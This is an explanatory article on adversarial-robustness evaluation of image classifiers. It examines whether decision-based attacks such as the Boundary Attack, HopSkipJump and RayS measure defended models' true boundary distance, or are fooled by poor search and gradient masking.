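# Do hard-label attacks reliably measure the robustness of defended models?

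## What does a hard-label attack measure, and what is gradient masking?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to see, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of a network that recognises a photograph of a tiger cat but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values.

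An attack is a program that searches for such inputs. Most attacks use detailed knowledge of the model. A hard-label attack (often called a "decision-based attack") uses only the label that the model predicts. It submits an altered image, uses the predicted label to choose the next image, and keeps the smallest alteration that changed the label.

Researchers run these attacks on defended models, which are trained or modified to resist adversarial examples. Defences are hard to test, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that most papers proposing one turn out to be wrong soon after publication. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence corrupts the gradient information that most attacks rely on but does not remove the adversarial examples. Hard-label attacks do not use that information, so many authors treat a good result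 against one as evidence that their defence works.

### The size of a change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original image x from the altered image x′ gives the perturbation δ, and a norm measures its size. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, define the two norms that hard-label attacks mostly use:

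- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. An L∞ limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. With values scaled from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 by the full amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1 but far exceeds the L∞ limit. A distance therefore means little unless we know the norm. Real attackers need not respect either norm, as Carlini and colleagues concede, but fixing one makes robustness something we could in principle compute.

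### What the attacker can see

A gradient-based attack needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and code. The attacker uses these to compute the gradient of the loss, which is how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a measure of how wrong the model's output is. A score-based attack uses only the scores returned by each query, which are the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The attacker can compare the scores of two nearly identical images to estimate the slope that a gradient would give directly.

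With hard labels, even that comparison fails, because two nearly identical images almost always get the same label. A query is informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. Hard-label attacks usually need many queries, and evaluators set a maximum number per image, called the query budget.

One defence, AAA, perturbs a model's output scores without changing the predicted label. In tests in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), it misled score-based attacks but gave no effective protection against hard-label ones.

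An attacker can also make adversarial examples on one model and try them on another, which is called a transfer attack. Chen and Gu reserve "black-box" for attackers who see scores, while other authors use it for any attacker without white-box access.

### The true distance, and why estimates err upwards

Take a deterministic model f, one that always returns the same label for the same input, and an image x that it classifies correctly. The true distance is

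d(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid images x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Strictly, this is a greatest lower bound, since the closest point may lie exactly on the boundary. In a targeted attack, the altered image must receive one chosen label t, so the condition becomes f(x′) = t. Fewer images meet this condition, which makes the targeted distance at least as large as the untargeted one. Research continues on both kinds of attack; *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, concerns targeted attacks.

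Suppose an attack returns an image x̂ that the model labels differently from x. Since d(x) is the minimum distance from x to any such image, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≥ d(x). The attack's distance estimate is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, however the attack found x̂.

A poor starting point or search rule, or a small query budget, can make an attack miss a closer example. Every miss leaves the estimate above d(x), and no search error can bring it below. Because these errors all make the model look more robust than it is, averaging over ten thousand images does not cancel them as it would cancel ordinary measurement noise. Evaluators usually can't correct for the error by computing d(x), because Carlini and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable in most cases. An attack's failure to find an adversarial example also does not prove that none exists within a given distance. Proving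 that requires a mathematical argument about the model, which gives a certified lower bound, a distance within which no perturbation changes the label.

The upper bound holds only if the model is deterministic and somebody checks x̂ itself against the real model and the original image. A randomized model can return a wrong label once and the right one a moment later. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct an earlier version of their attack, which ran several stages in a row and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore grow to several times the permitted 8/255. Stanislav Fort, who had co-written the defence, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the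 original data.

### From distances to published numbers

Papers condense the distances for a few hundred or a few thousand images into one figure. Some give the average distance to the boundary, while Brendel and colleagues give the median of ‖δ‖₂²/N, where N is the number of values in an image. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) ran Brendel and colleagues' attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images and reported 0.0000073 for a standard network and 0.000035 for their defended one. Multiplying by 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and taking the square root turns these figures into median L2 distances of about 0.15 and 0.33. The distance a little more than doubles, although the reported figure rises nearly fivefold because it is squared.

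The most common figure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to a threshold ε. Chen and Gu count an attack on an image as successful if the boundary distance it found is at most ε, so robust accuracy is the share of images that the model originally classified correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. Papers that report an attack success rate usually give the share of attacked images whose distance is at most ε.

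An invented example shows how errors in distance pass into robust accuracy. Five images, all correctly classified, have these L∞ distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | True distance | Attack's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 11 |
| D | 10 | 12 |
| E | 14 | 20 |

The true median is 7 and the estimated median is 11; the true average is 8 and the estimated average is 11.2. At a threshold of 8, only D and E are safe, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. The evaluator reports 80% because the attack also found no adversarial examples within the threshold for B and C. The true and estimated accuracies are both 80% at a threshold of 4 and both 20% at 13, even though the attack's errors are the same at every threshold.

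An overestimate affects robust accuracy only when the threshold falls between the true distance and the estimate. The largest error in the table, on image E, makes no difference at any of these thresholds. For the same attack and model, the measured robust accuracy can therefore be correct at one ε and twice the true value at another.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent, a typical gradient-based attack, computes the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The attack fails if the gradient is zero, because the image does not change, or if the gradient points the wrong way, because the changes don't help the attack. The evaluator then records the image as robust.

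Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier whose output probabilities are so extreme that the computer rounds the loss, and therefore the gradient, to zero. Masking raises a gradient-based attack's estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example without changing the true distance.

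In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sorted the gradient masking that results from a defence's design into three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of sixteen levels before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero except at the points where the rounded value jumps, where it does not exist. A perturbation that pushes enough pixels over a rounding edge still changes the label. Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to run the defence unchanged when computing the label and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

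Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. If a defence crops each image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one crop may be a poor guide to the gradient for the next. Averaging gradients over many random draws largely solves this problem.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that cleans an image by passing it through a network a hundred times. The gradient calculation multiplies one factor for each pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. Neither product is much use for choosing a step. For such defences, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in other variables so that the gradient did not have to go through the repeated passes.

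They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some later defences have the same problem. The defence that Zhang and colleagues re-examined had 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, but only about 11% under attacks designed around its randomness and unusual voting step. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence based on image compression that withstands attacks using gradients computed through it but fails against attacks that avoid those gradients.

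Adversarial training is the main defence to have survived this kind of scrutiny. It generates adversarial examples against the model during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the best-known version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.031.

### Hard-label results as evidence in defence papers

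An attacker with white-box access can do everything that an attacker without it can do. If an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, something is probably wrong with the gradients, and Athalye and colleagues list this result among the warning signs of masking. Researchers who propose defences often run a hard-label attack, find that it does no better than the gradient-based ones, and conclude that their defence does not mask gradients.

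Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, tested a defence that replaces a network's final output with a vote among its inner layers. The defence kept 50% accuracy on images from Brendel and colleagues' hard-label attack and 48% under projected gradient descent, and Tiwari and colleagues took the consistent results as showing that it "is not masking the gradients". But they counted only images on which the attack had already succeeded, and the undefended network scores 0% on those, so the attack appears to have searched for the undefended network's boundary. If so, the 50% measures how well adversarial examples transfer to the defended model and is weak evidence of how far away that model's own boundary lies.

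In a more recent example from malware detection, *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that gradient-based attacks evaded its defence 31.2% to 37.2% of the time, while HopSkipJump, a hard-label attack, succeeded 18.7% of the time with at most 3,000 queries per sample. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi interpret this pattern as genuine robustness. But a poor search by the hard-label attack would produce the same pattern, and there is some reason to suspect one, because the defence makes random passes through the network and rounds its inputs. Elsewhere they attribute their good result against one gradient-based attack to "the gradient disruption caused by our adaptive quantization mechanism", which is close to a description of masking. *INSIGHT* (2025), a system for explaining the traces that image generators leave, draws a similar conclusion about robustness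 from one hard-label and one score-based attack.

The results in Kulkarni and Weng's *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) show the test both working and failing. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and added various defences that operate when the model classifies an image. They compared AutoAttack, a standard set of mainly gradient-based attacks, with Chen and Gu's hard-label attack RayS at 10,000 queries per image. The last column counts an image as robust only if it withstood all nine attacks they tried.

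| Model | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | RayS | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.71% | 52.50% | 59.94% | 52.45% |
| With the CAAA defence | 85.71% | 75.51% | 60.14% | 52.45% |
| With Kulkarni and Weng's defence | 85.11% | 54.81% | 85.00% | 53.36% |

On CAAA, the hard-label attack RayS worked as its users hope. AutoAttack suggested a gain of 23 points, RayS found almost no gain, and Kulkarni and Weng diagnosed gradient masking. Their own defence adds random noise to the image in the first of its two passes through the network. RayS left its accuracy at 85.00%, within 0.11 points of its accuracy without an attack. Kulkarni and Weng concluded that the defence's gradients were usable, partly because AutoAttack was also stronger than a score-based attack, and they may well be right. But the 85.00% overstates the defence's robustness by more than 31 points,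 since other attacks had already reduced accuracy to 53.36%. Even the images that RayS produced against the base model were more effective, reducing the defended model's accuracy to 72.73%.

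## How do hard-label attacks search for the nearest adversarial example?

RayS missed an adversarial example within the perturbation limit on nearly a third of the test images when it attacked Kulkarni and Weng's defence. Whether a search misses such examples depends on where it starts and how it uses each label the model returns.

The Boundary Attack, OPT, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS differ on both points but share a basic plan. They find some perturbation that changes the label, however large, and then shrink it. Once an attack has found one image with a wrong label, the evaluator can stop it at any time and still have an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

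### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, starts by filling an image with random pixel values, and draws again until the model's label differs from the original one. For a targeted attack it starts from any image that the model puts in the target class. Either way, the starting image usually looks nothing like the original. The attack then repeats four steps:

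1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original image.
2. Add the noise and adjust the result so that it lies as far from the original as before. The image has now moved sideways, around a sphere centred on the original.
3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

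The result is a random walk along the decision boundary that drifts towards the original image. The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of small sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of the step, and the attack shortens it. The attack adjusts the inward step by its success rate in the same way, and has converged when the inward step shrinks to zero.

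The method is simple but needs many queries, because a rejected image provides almost no information. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, and it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. A strong gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 16,000 runs of the network and as many gradient calculations, and DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, needed 7 runs and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack finds changes too small to see long before it converges, but an evaluator who wants to measure the smallest distance has to let it converge.

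### OPT and Sign-OPT

A label is hard to optimise because it stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced it with a quantity that usually changes smoothly, the distance to the boundary in a given direction. For an original image x and a direction θ, their attack OPT minimises

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x).

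Dividing θ by its length makes λ the distance travelled. If the label never changes along the ray, g(θ) is infinite by convention. Every other image lies in some direction from x, so the smallest value of g over all directions is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Finding the best direction is still hard, because the space has 3,072 dimensions, or many more for larger images.

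To measure g in its starting direction, OPT queries evenly spaced points along the ray until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to locate the boundary. It needs the evenly spaced points because a ray can enter a region with a wrong label, leave it and later enter another. Suppose the label is wrong between 0.40 and 0.45 and again beyond 0.90. A binary search over the whole range from 0 to 1 tests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, gets the original label each time, and settles on 0.90. Steps of 0.03 reach the wrong label at 0.42, and halving the last interval then locates the correct boundary at 0.40. Steps longer than 0.05 could skip the nearer region, and OPT would then overestimate g. Later measurements take fewer queries because OPT starts from the previous distance, moves it up or down by 1% at a time until the label changes, and runs a binary search there.

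To improve the direction, OPT adds a small random vector to θ, measures g again and computes

[g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u,

where u is the random vector and β is 0.005. If g has risen, this expression points along u, and if g has fallen, it points the opposite way. The average over 20 random vectors is a rough gradient of g, and the attack turns θ a little in the opposite direction. This gradient describes the shape of the boundary, and OPT builds it entirely from labels.

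Each measurement of g takes tens of queries, so one update takes several hundred. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a single query to find only whether g rises or falls when θ changes. It adds a small random vector to θ and queries the model at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If the model returns the original label, the boundary in that direction should be farther away, and the vector gets the sign +1. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer and the sign is −1. Sign-OPT multiplies each vector by its sign, averages 200 of the results, moves θ a step against the average, and only then measures g in full. To choose its starting direction, it measures g along 100 random directions and takes the one with the smallest value.

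The sign −1 is always correct, because the query found a wrong label at the old distance. But the sign +1 can be incorrect, because the ray may have entered and left a region with a wrong label before reaching that distance.

An average of signed random vectors is a crude gradient. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked out how crude. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient of g, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For q random directions at right angles to one another, in an image with d values, the expected squared cosine is

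[1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / d.

With 200 directions and a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.042, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.20 and an angle of 78°. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the cosine falls to about 0.03 and the angle is 88°. Each step is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but the attack makes progress because a small part of the movement goes downhill. Xu and colleagues' own attack, ARS-OPT, uses the same kind of estimate but adds momentum by extrapolating from earlier steps and estimating the gradient at the extrapolated point.

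### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also combine signs into a direction, but they probe the boundary around a single point. Their attack usually starts by blending the original image with random noise until the label changes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current image and the original, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
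2. Estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the boundary into the wrong-label region.
3. Take a step in that direction. In round t the attack first tries the current distance from the original divided by √t, then halves the step until the label is wrong.

The binary search at the start of the next round pulls the image back towards the original.

Stepping away from the boundary can help an attack get closer to the original image, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the label is wrong everywhere above height 1, so the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1. The attack has reached the boundary at (2, 1), which is 2.24 from the original. The direction away from the boundary is straight up, and a step of 2.24 leads to (2, 3.24). The straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.62, 1), which is 1.18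 from the original. Two more rounds reduce the distance to 1.06 and then 1.02.

This example assumes that the attack knows which way is up. To define that direction in general, let S(x′) be the highest score that the model gives to any other class minus its score for the original class. S is positive where the label is wrong, negative where it is right and zero on the boundary. The gradient of S at the boundary is perpendicular to it and points into the wrong-label region. A hard-label attacker cannot see S, only its sign φ, which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one. At a boundary image xₜ, HopSkipJump draws B random vectors u of length 1 and computes

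(1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu) u.

Here δ is the length of a small probe, not the whole perturbation. The attack reverses the vectors that don't lead to a wrong label before averaging, so that every vector pushes the average towards the wrong-label side. It uses 100√t probes in round t. For L∞ distances, it keeps only the sign of each value in the estimate, and it pulls the image back by capping the change to each pixel value instead of shrinking all changes in proportion.

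A binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, so more probes land on one side than the other. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of φ from each φ before multiplying by u, which reduces the random error when the split is very uneven.

#### How accurate is the estimated direction?

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions about S in their analysis. The first is that its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, moving any distance s changes the gradient by at most Ls. This limits how sharply the boundary can bend. The second is that the gradient's length never falls below some positive value at the boundary.

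Their Theorem 2 concerns the expected estimate, the average that the attack would get from infinitely many probes around a point exactly on the boundary. The cosine of the angle between this and the true gradient ∇S is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where d is again the number of values in the image. Shorter probes improve the bound, and the cosine approaches 1 as δ approaches zero. But if the probes are too short compared with the small gap that the binary search leaves, they nearly all land on the same side and carry almost no information. Chen and colleagues set δ = r/d, where r is the distance from the original image at the start of the round. With this choice d cancels. Writing k for Lr/‖∇S‖, the bound becomes

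1 − (9/8)k².

The number k is the ratio of the most the gradient could change over the distance r to its present size. At k = 0.3 the bound is 1 − 1.125 × 0.3², or about 0.90, so the expected estimate is at most 26° off. The bound falls to 0.72 at k = 0.5 and to zero near k = 0.94. At k = 1 it is −0.125, which no longer guarantees even that the expected estimate points into the wrong-label region. An appendix to the paper gives a probe length ten times larger, and k would then have to be ten times smaller for the same guarantee.

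The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the attack may still work when k is 1 or more. The proof must account for probes that run almost parallel to the boundary, because a slight bend in the boundary can reverse their labels. With k = 1 and a CIFAR-10 image, only about 0.7% of probes are in this group. However, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the average probe contributes only about 0.014 along the gradient. The proof allows the doubtful probes to shift the average by three times their share, about 0.022, which would outweigh that contribution. A shift near that size would require their errors to align, but random probes point in many directions, so the errors mostly cancel.

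A small k does not make any single estimate accurate, either. Real rounds use at most a few hundred probes in the early stages. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a typical cosine of only about 0.14 for 100 probes of a CIFAR-10 image, even if every sign is right.

### RayS

Chen and Gu designed RayS for the L∞ norm. Once one value in an image has changed by some amount, changing all the others by the same amount does not increase the L∞ distance. RayS therefore considers only directions in which every value goes up or down by an equal amount, each written as a list of +1s and −1s. Chen and Gu cite evidence that projected gradient descent also mostly ends at the corners of the allowed region, which lie in these directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² such directions, but the attack no longer has to estimate a gradient.

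RayS begins with a list of signs, one for each value in the image, all set to +1, which brightens the whole image. It flips every sign at once, then the signs in each half of the list, each quarter and so on, down to single values. It keeps a new direction only if the boundary is nearer that way than in the best direction so far. Flipping large blocks saves queries because neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way, but it saves fewer when they don't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that RayS cuts the list into equal pieces without regard to the patterns in the image, so a block can contain values that should move in opposite directions. When RayS flips such a block, some of the changes help and others hurt, and the two effects cancel.

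RayS saves further queries by checking each new direction before measuring it. It makes one query at the shortest distance found so far and drops the direction if the model returns the original label. If the label is wrong, the boundary must be nearer, and a binary search between zero and that distance locates it. A midpoint with the original label becomes the new lower end of the range, and a midpoint with a wrong label becomes the new upper end. (The pseudocode in Chen and Gu's paper mistakenly swaps these two updates.) The search returns the upper end, where the label is wrong.

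For example, suppose the best L∞ distance so far is 12/255 and the boundary in a new direction is at 10/255. The fast check at 12 gives a wrong label, so RayS starts a binary search. It gets the original label at 6 and 9 and a wrong label at 10.5, so it continues between 9 and 10.5. If the boundary were at 14 instead, the fast check would give the original label and RayS would reject the direction after that one query.

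Sign-OPT makes the same kind of query but uses the answer, good or bad, to estimate a gradient. In both attacks, the fast check can wrongly reject a direction when the ray passes through a nearby region with a wrong label but is back under the original label at the tested distance.

RayS also needs many queries to finish. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image, from the whole list down to single values, takes 4,095 block flips and then 3,072 single flips. That requires at least 7,167 queries, because each flip uses one even if the fast check rejects it. The same pass over a 224 × 224 ImageNet image takes more than 412,000. Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries per image in their ImageNet tests, so any attack that used its full budget was still flipping blocks of about 18 values or more when it stopped.

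### Local and global optima

The true distance is a global optimum, meaning that no other direction leads to a nearer boundary. At a local optimum, no small change of direction leads to a nearer boundary, but a very different direction might. None of the convergence theorems for these attacks guarantees that they find the true distance.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 for HopSkipJump shows that the line from the original image to the attack's current image gets closer to meeting the boundary at a right angle as the attack proceeds. A point where it does so is stationary, meaning that a very small move along the boundary leaves the distance to the original image almost unchanged. The theorem assumes a model with two classes, the two conditions on S given above, and a step in round t equal to the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. It also assumes that the attacker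 can use the gradient of S itself, which a hard-label attacker never has. In practice, the attack estimates the gradient and uses q = 1/2, just outside the theorem's range.

Even with exact gradients, an attack can converge to a stationary point that is much farther from the original image than the nearest adversarial example is. In the earlier setup, the original image is at (0, 0) and the label is wrong above height 1. Suppose the label is also wrong below height −0.5. The function S = (y − 1)(y + 0.5), where y is the height, has this boundary and satisfies both conditions on S. An attack that starts in the upper region still converges to a distance of 1, and running more rounds doesn't lead it to the true minimum distance, which is 0.5 in the opposite direction.

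OPT has a similar guarantee of converging to a stationary point. The 2018 paper by Cheng and colleagues shows that if g has a Lipschitz gradient and the attack measures g accurately enough, the gradient of g becomes as small as desired in a number of updates that grows in proportion to d.

The theorem for Sign-OPT is weaker. Under similar assumptions about g, and one more about the noise in the gradient estimates, Cheng and colleagues bound the expected size of the gradient after T updates with Q random vectors each by a constant times

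√d/√T + d/√Q.

More updates shrink the first term but not the second. With Q = 200 and a CIFAR-10 image, d/√Q is about 217. The theorem does not guarantee that the attack gets close to a stationary point, however long it runs, unless Q also grows. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Q did not seem to affect where the attack ended up, so the bound may be very loose.

For ARS-OPT, Xu and colleagues go further and bound the gap between the attack's result and the optimum. But they build on an accelerated search method whose known rates depend on convexity as well as smoothness. When two wrong-label regions lie on opposite sides of an image, g is not convex, because it has at least two separate valleys in which a search could get stuck.

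Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the basic version of RayS, which flips one sign at a time, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. Flipping two signs together might still improve it. The block version helps only when those signs form one of its blocks. For an image with four values, it tries flipping all four signs, then the first two, the last two, and each one alone. It never flips just the middle two in one trial, so it can reach that combination only through intermediate directions that are each an improvement.

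RayS can miss the true distance even if it finds the best direction in its search set, because it only tries directions that change every value by the same amount. If the only nearby adversarial examples change a few values and barely change the rest, all of its rays may miss them.

Liu and colleagues prove that the sign-flipping search can eventually match the fast gradient sign method, a gradient-based attack that moves every pixel value once in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This helps explain why RayS works without gradients, but the fast gradient sign method is a weak benchmark for finding nearby adversarial examples. On Brendel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its typical perturbation was about twice as long as DeepFool's. According to Liu and colleagues' first theorem, random sampling would need about 15 trillion sign directions to have an even chance of reaching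 a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image.

A search can end at different local minima depending on where it starts. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended at two different perturbations. These were similar in size, so in that case it made little difference which one the attack found. But Chen and colleagues warned that targeted HopSkipJump, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, may get stuck in a "bad local minimum".

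In a targeted attack that uses RayS's sign directions, most starting directions do not reach the target class. *GuidedRay* reports that, on ImageNet, directions based on an image of the target class reached it 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions based on an image from another class. GuidedRay therefore screens many varied directions based on target-class images, using one query for each, and starts RayS's search only after finding one that reaches the target class.

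## Why were these attacks expected to see through gradient masking?

Local optima and wrongly rejected directions can spoil a search on any model, defended or not, but researchers had good reason to expect hard-label attacks to be unaffected by gradient masking. These attacks receive only labels, so if a defence alters a model's gradients and scores but none of its labels, they receive the same information. Brendel and colleagues called the attacks "immune to such defences".

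### The invariance argument

Suppose two deterministic models give the same label to every possible image, however much their scores differ. If we run the same hard-label attack on both, with the same original image and the same random numbers, the first query is the same because the attack has not yet received any labels. Both models return the same label, and the attack uses that label to compute its second query, so the second query is the same too. The same reasoning applies to every later query, so the attack ends at the same image on both models and reports the same distance.

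The true distance is also the same, because its definition depends only on labels. If g is f with a defence added, the defence has not made the model more robust, and the attack correctly finds no gain.

Multiplying a model's logits by 100 is a simple example. Logits are the numbers, one for each class, that a network computes just before its probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

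pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, and the second probability becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the second and third probabilities to 0 and the first to 1.

Gradient-based attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

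(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the other classes.

In the example, the three factors in front of the logit gradients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016 before the logits are multiplied by 100 and exactly zero afterwards, so projected gradient descent cannot move. But the same logit is still the largest at every image, so the decision boundary does not move. HopSkipJump's estimate of the direction away from the boundary does not get worse either. If S is a difference between logits, the multiplication raises both L and ‖∇S‖ a hundredfold and leaves k = Lr/‖∇S‖ unchanged.

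Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a CIFAR-10 model. The model had 81.30% accuracy without an attack and 79.67% under a gradient-based attack on the cross-entropy loss. A similar attack, using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, reduced its accuracy to 44.50%.

Gradient-based attacks can also avoid this form of masking. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the image its gradient-based attack returns. The proof covers only those two changes, while the hard-label argument covers every change that preserves the labels, including ones the evaluator has not thought of.

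Score-based attacks have no such protection. In the example, they would get probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 for both the image and its close neighbours. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore overgeneralises when it concludes that black-box attacks are "not affected by gradient masking" because they have no access to gradients. Its own black-box attack, SPSA, uses scores, and Carlini and colleagues warn that some forms of masking stop score-based attacks.

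Some defences target only score-based attacks. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the logits by a random factor, which distorts the scores but preserves the label. They state that their defence is not effective against hard-label attacks.

Hard-label attacks also have an advantage because they search along the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues note that many robust training methods create a plateau around each image, where the model's scores barely change. A gradient-based attack usually starts on this plateau, while a hard-label attack starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original. Even in ordinary networks, gradients can be much larger near the boundary than around the original image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient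 of one loss function as 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

### What the argument leaves open

If an attack measures a distance of 0.3 on the original model when the true distance is 0.2, it also measures 0.3 after someone masks the gradients. The argument shows that masking adds no error, but it doesn't limit the error that was already there.

It also requires the labels to stay the same at every image the attack might query, and most of those images are unlike the ones in the test set. They include random noise, blends of noise and photographs, and points just on either side of the boundary. A defence can preserve a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and still change the labels of many of these images.

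Few defences meet the condition of leaving every label unchanged. Rounding the pixel values, cleaning the image and retraining the network all change some labels, and adversarial training is meant to. These changes alter the shape of the boundary, so the attack's search may work better or worse than before. For example, the invariance argument does not cover Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's malware defence, which rounds its inputs.

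Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that defences "can do less to accidentally prevent" hard-label attacks, but also that other styles of defence can fool attacks that use no gradients.

### The Boundary Attack on defensive distillation

Brendel and colleagues tested their claim of immunity on defensive distillation, an early defence that masks gradients in nearly the same way as the example. Its designers first trained a network with the logits divided by a number T, the temperature, before softmax. They recorded this network's probabilities for the training images, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but set T to 1 when they used it.

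During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual to compensate for the division by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in a standard network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, logits this large saturate the softmax and the gradients vanish.

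The defence at first seemed to work well, cutting the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to about 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by T again inside the attack and made two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on a standard network.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only a model's predicted labels, on standard and distilled networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits). They report medians of ‖δ‖₂²/N, which the third column converts to L2 distances.

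| Network | Boundary Attack, median ‖δ‖₂²/N | As an L2 distance | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0036 | 1.68 | works |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.0042 | 1.81 | fails |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0000056 | 0.13 | works |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.000013 | 0.20 | fails |

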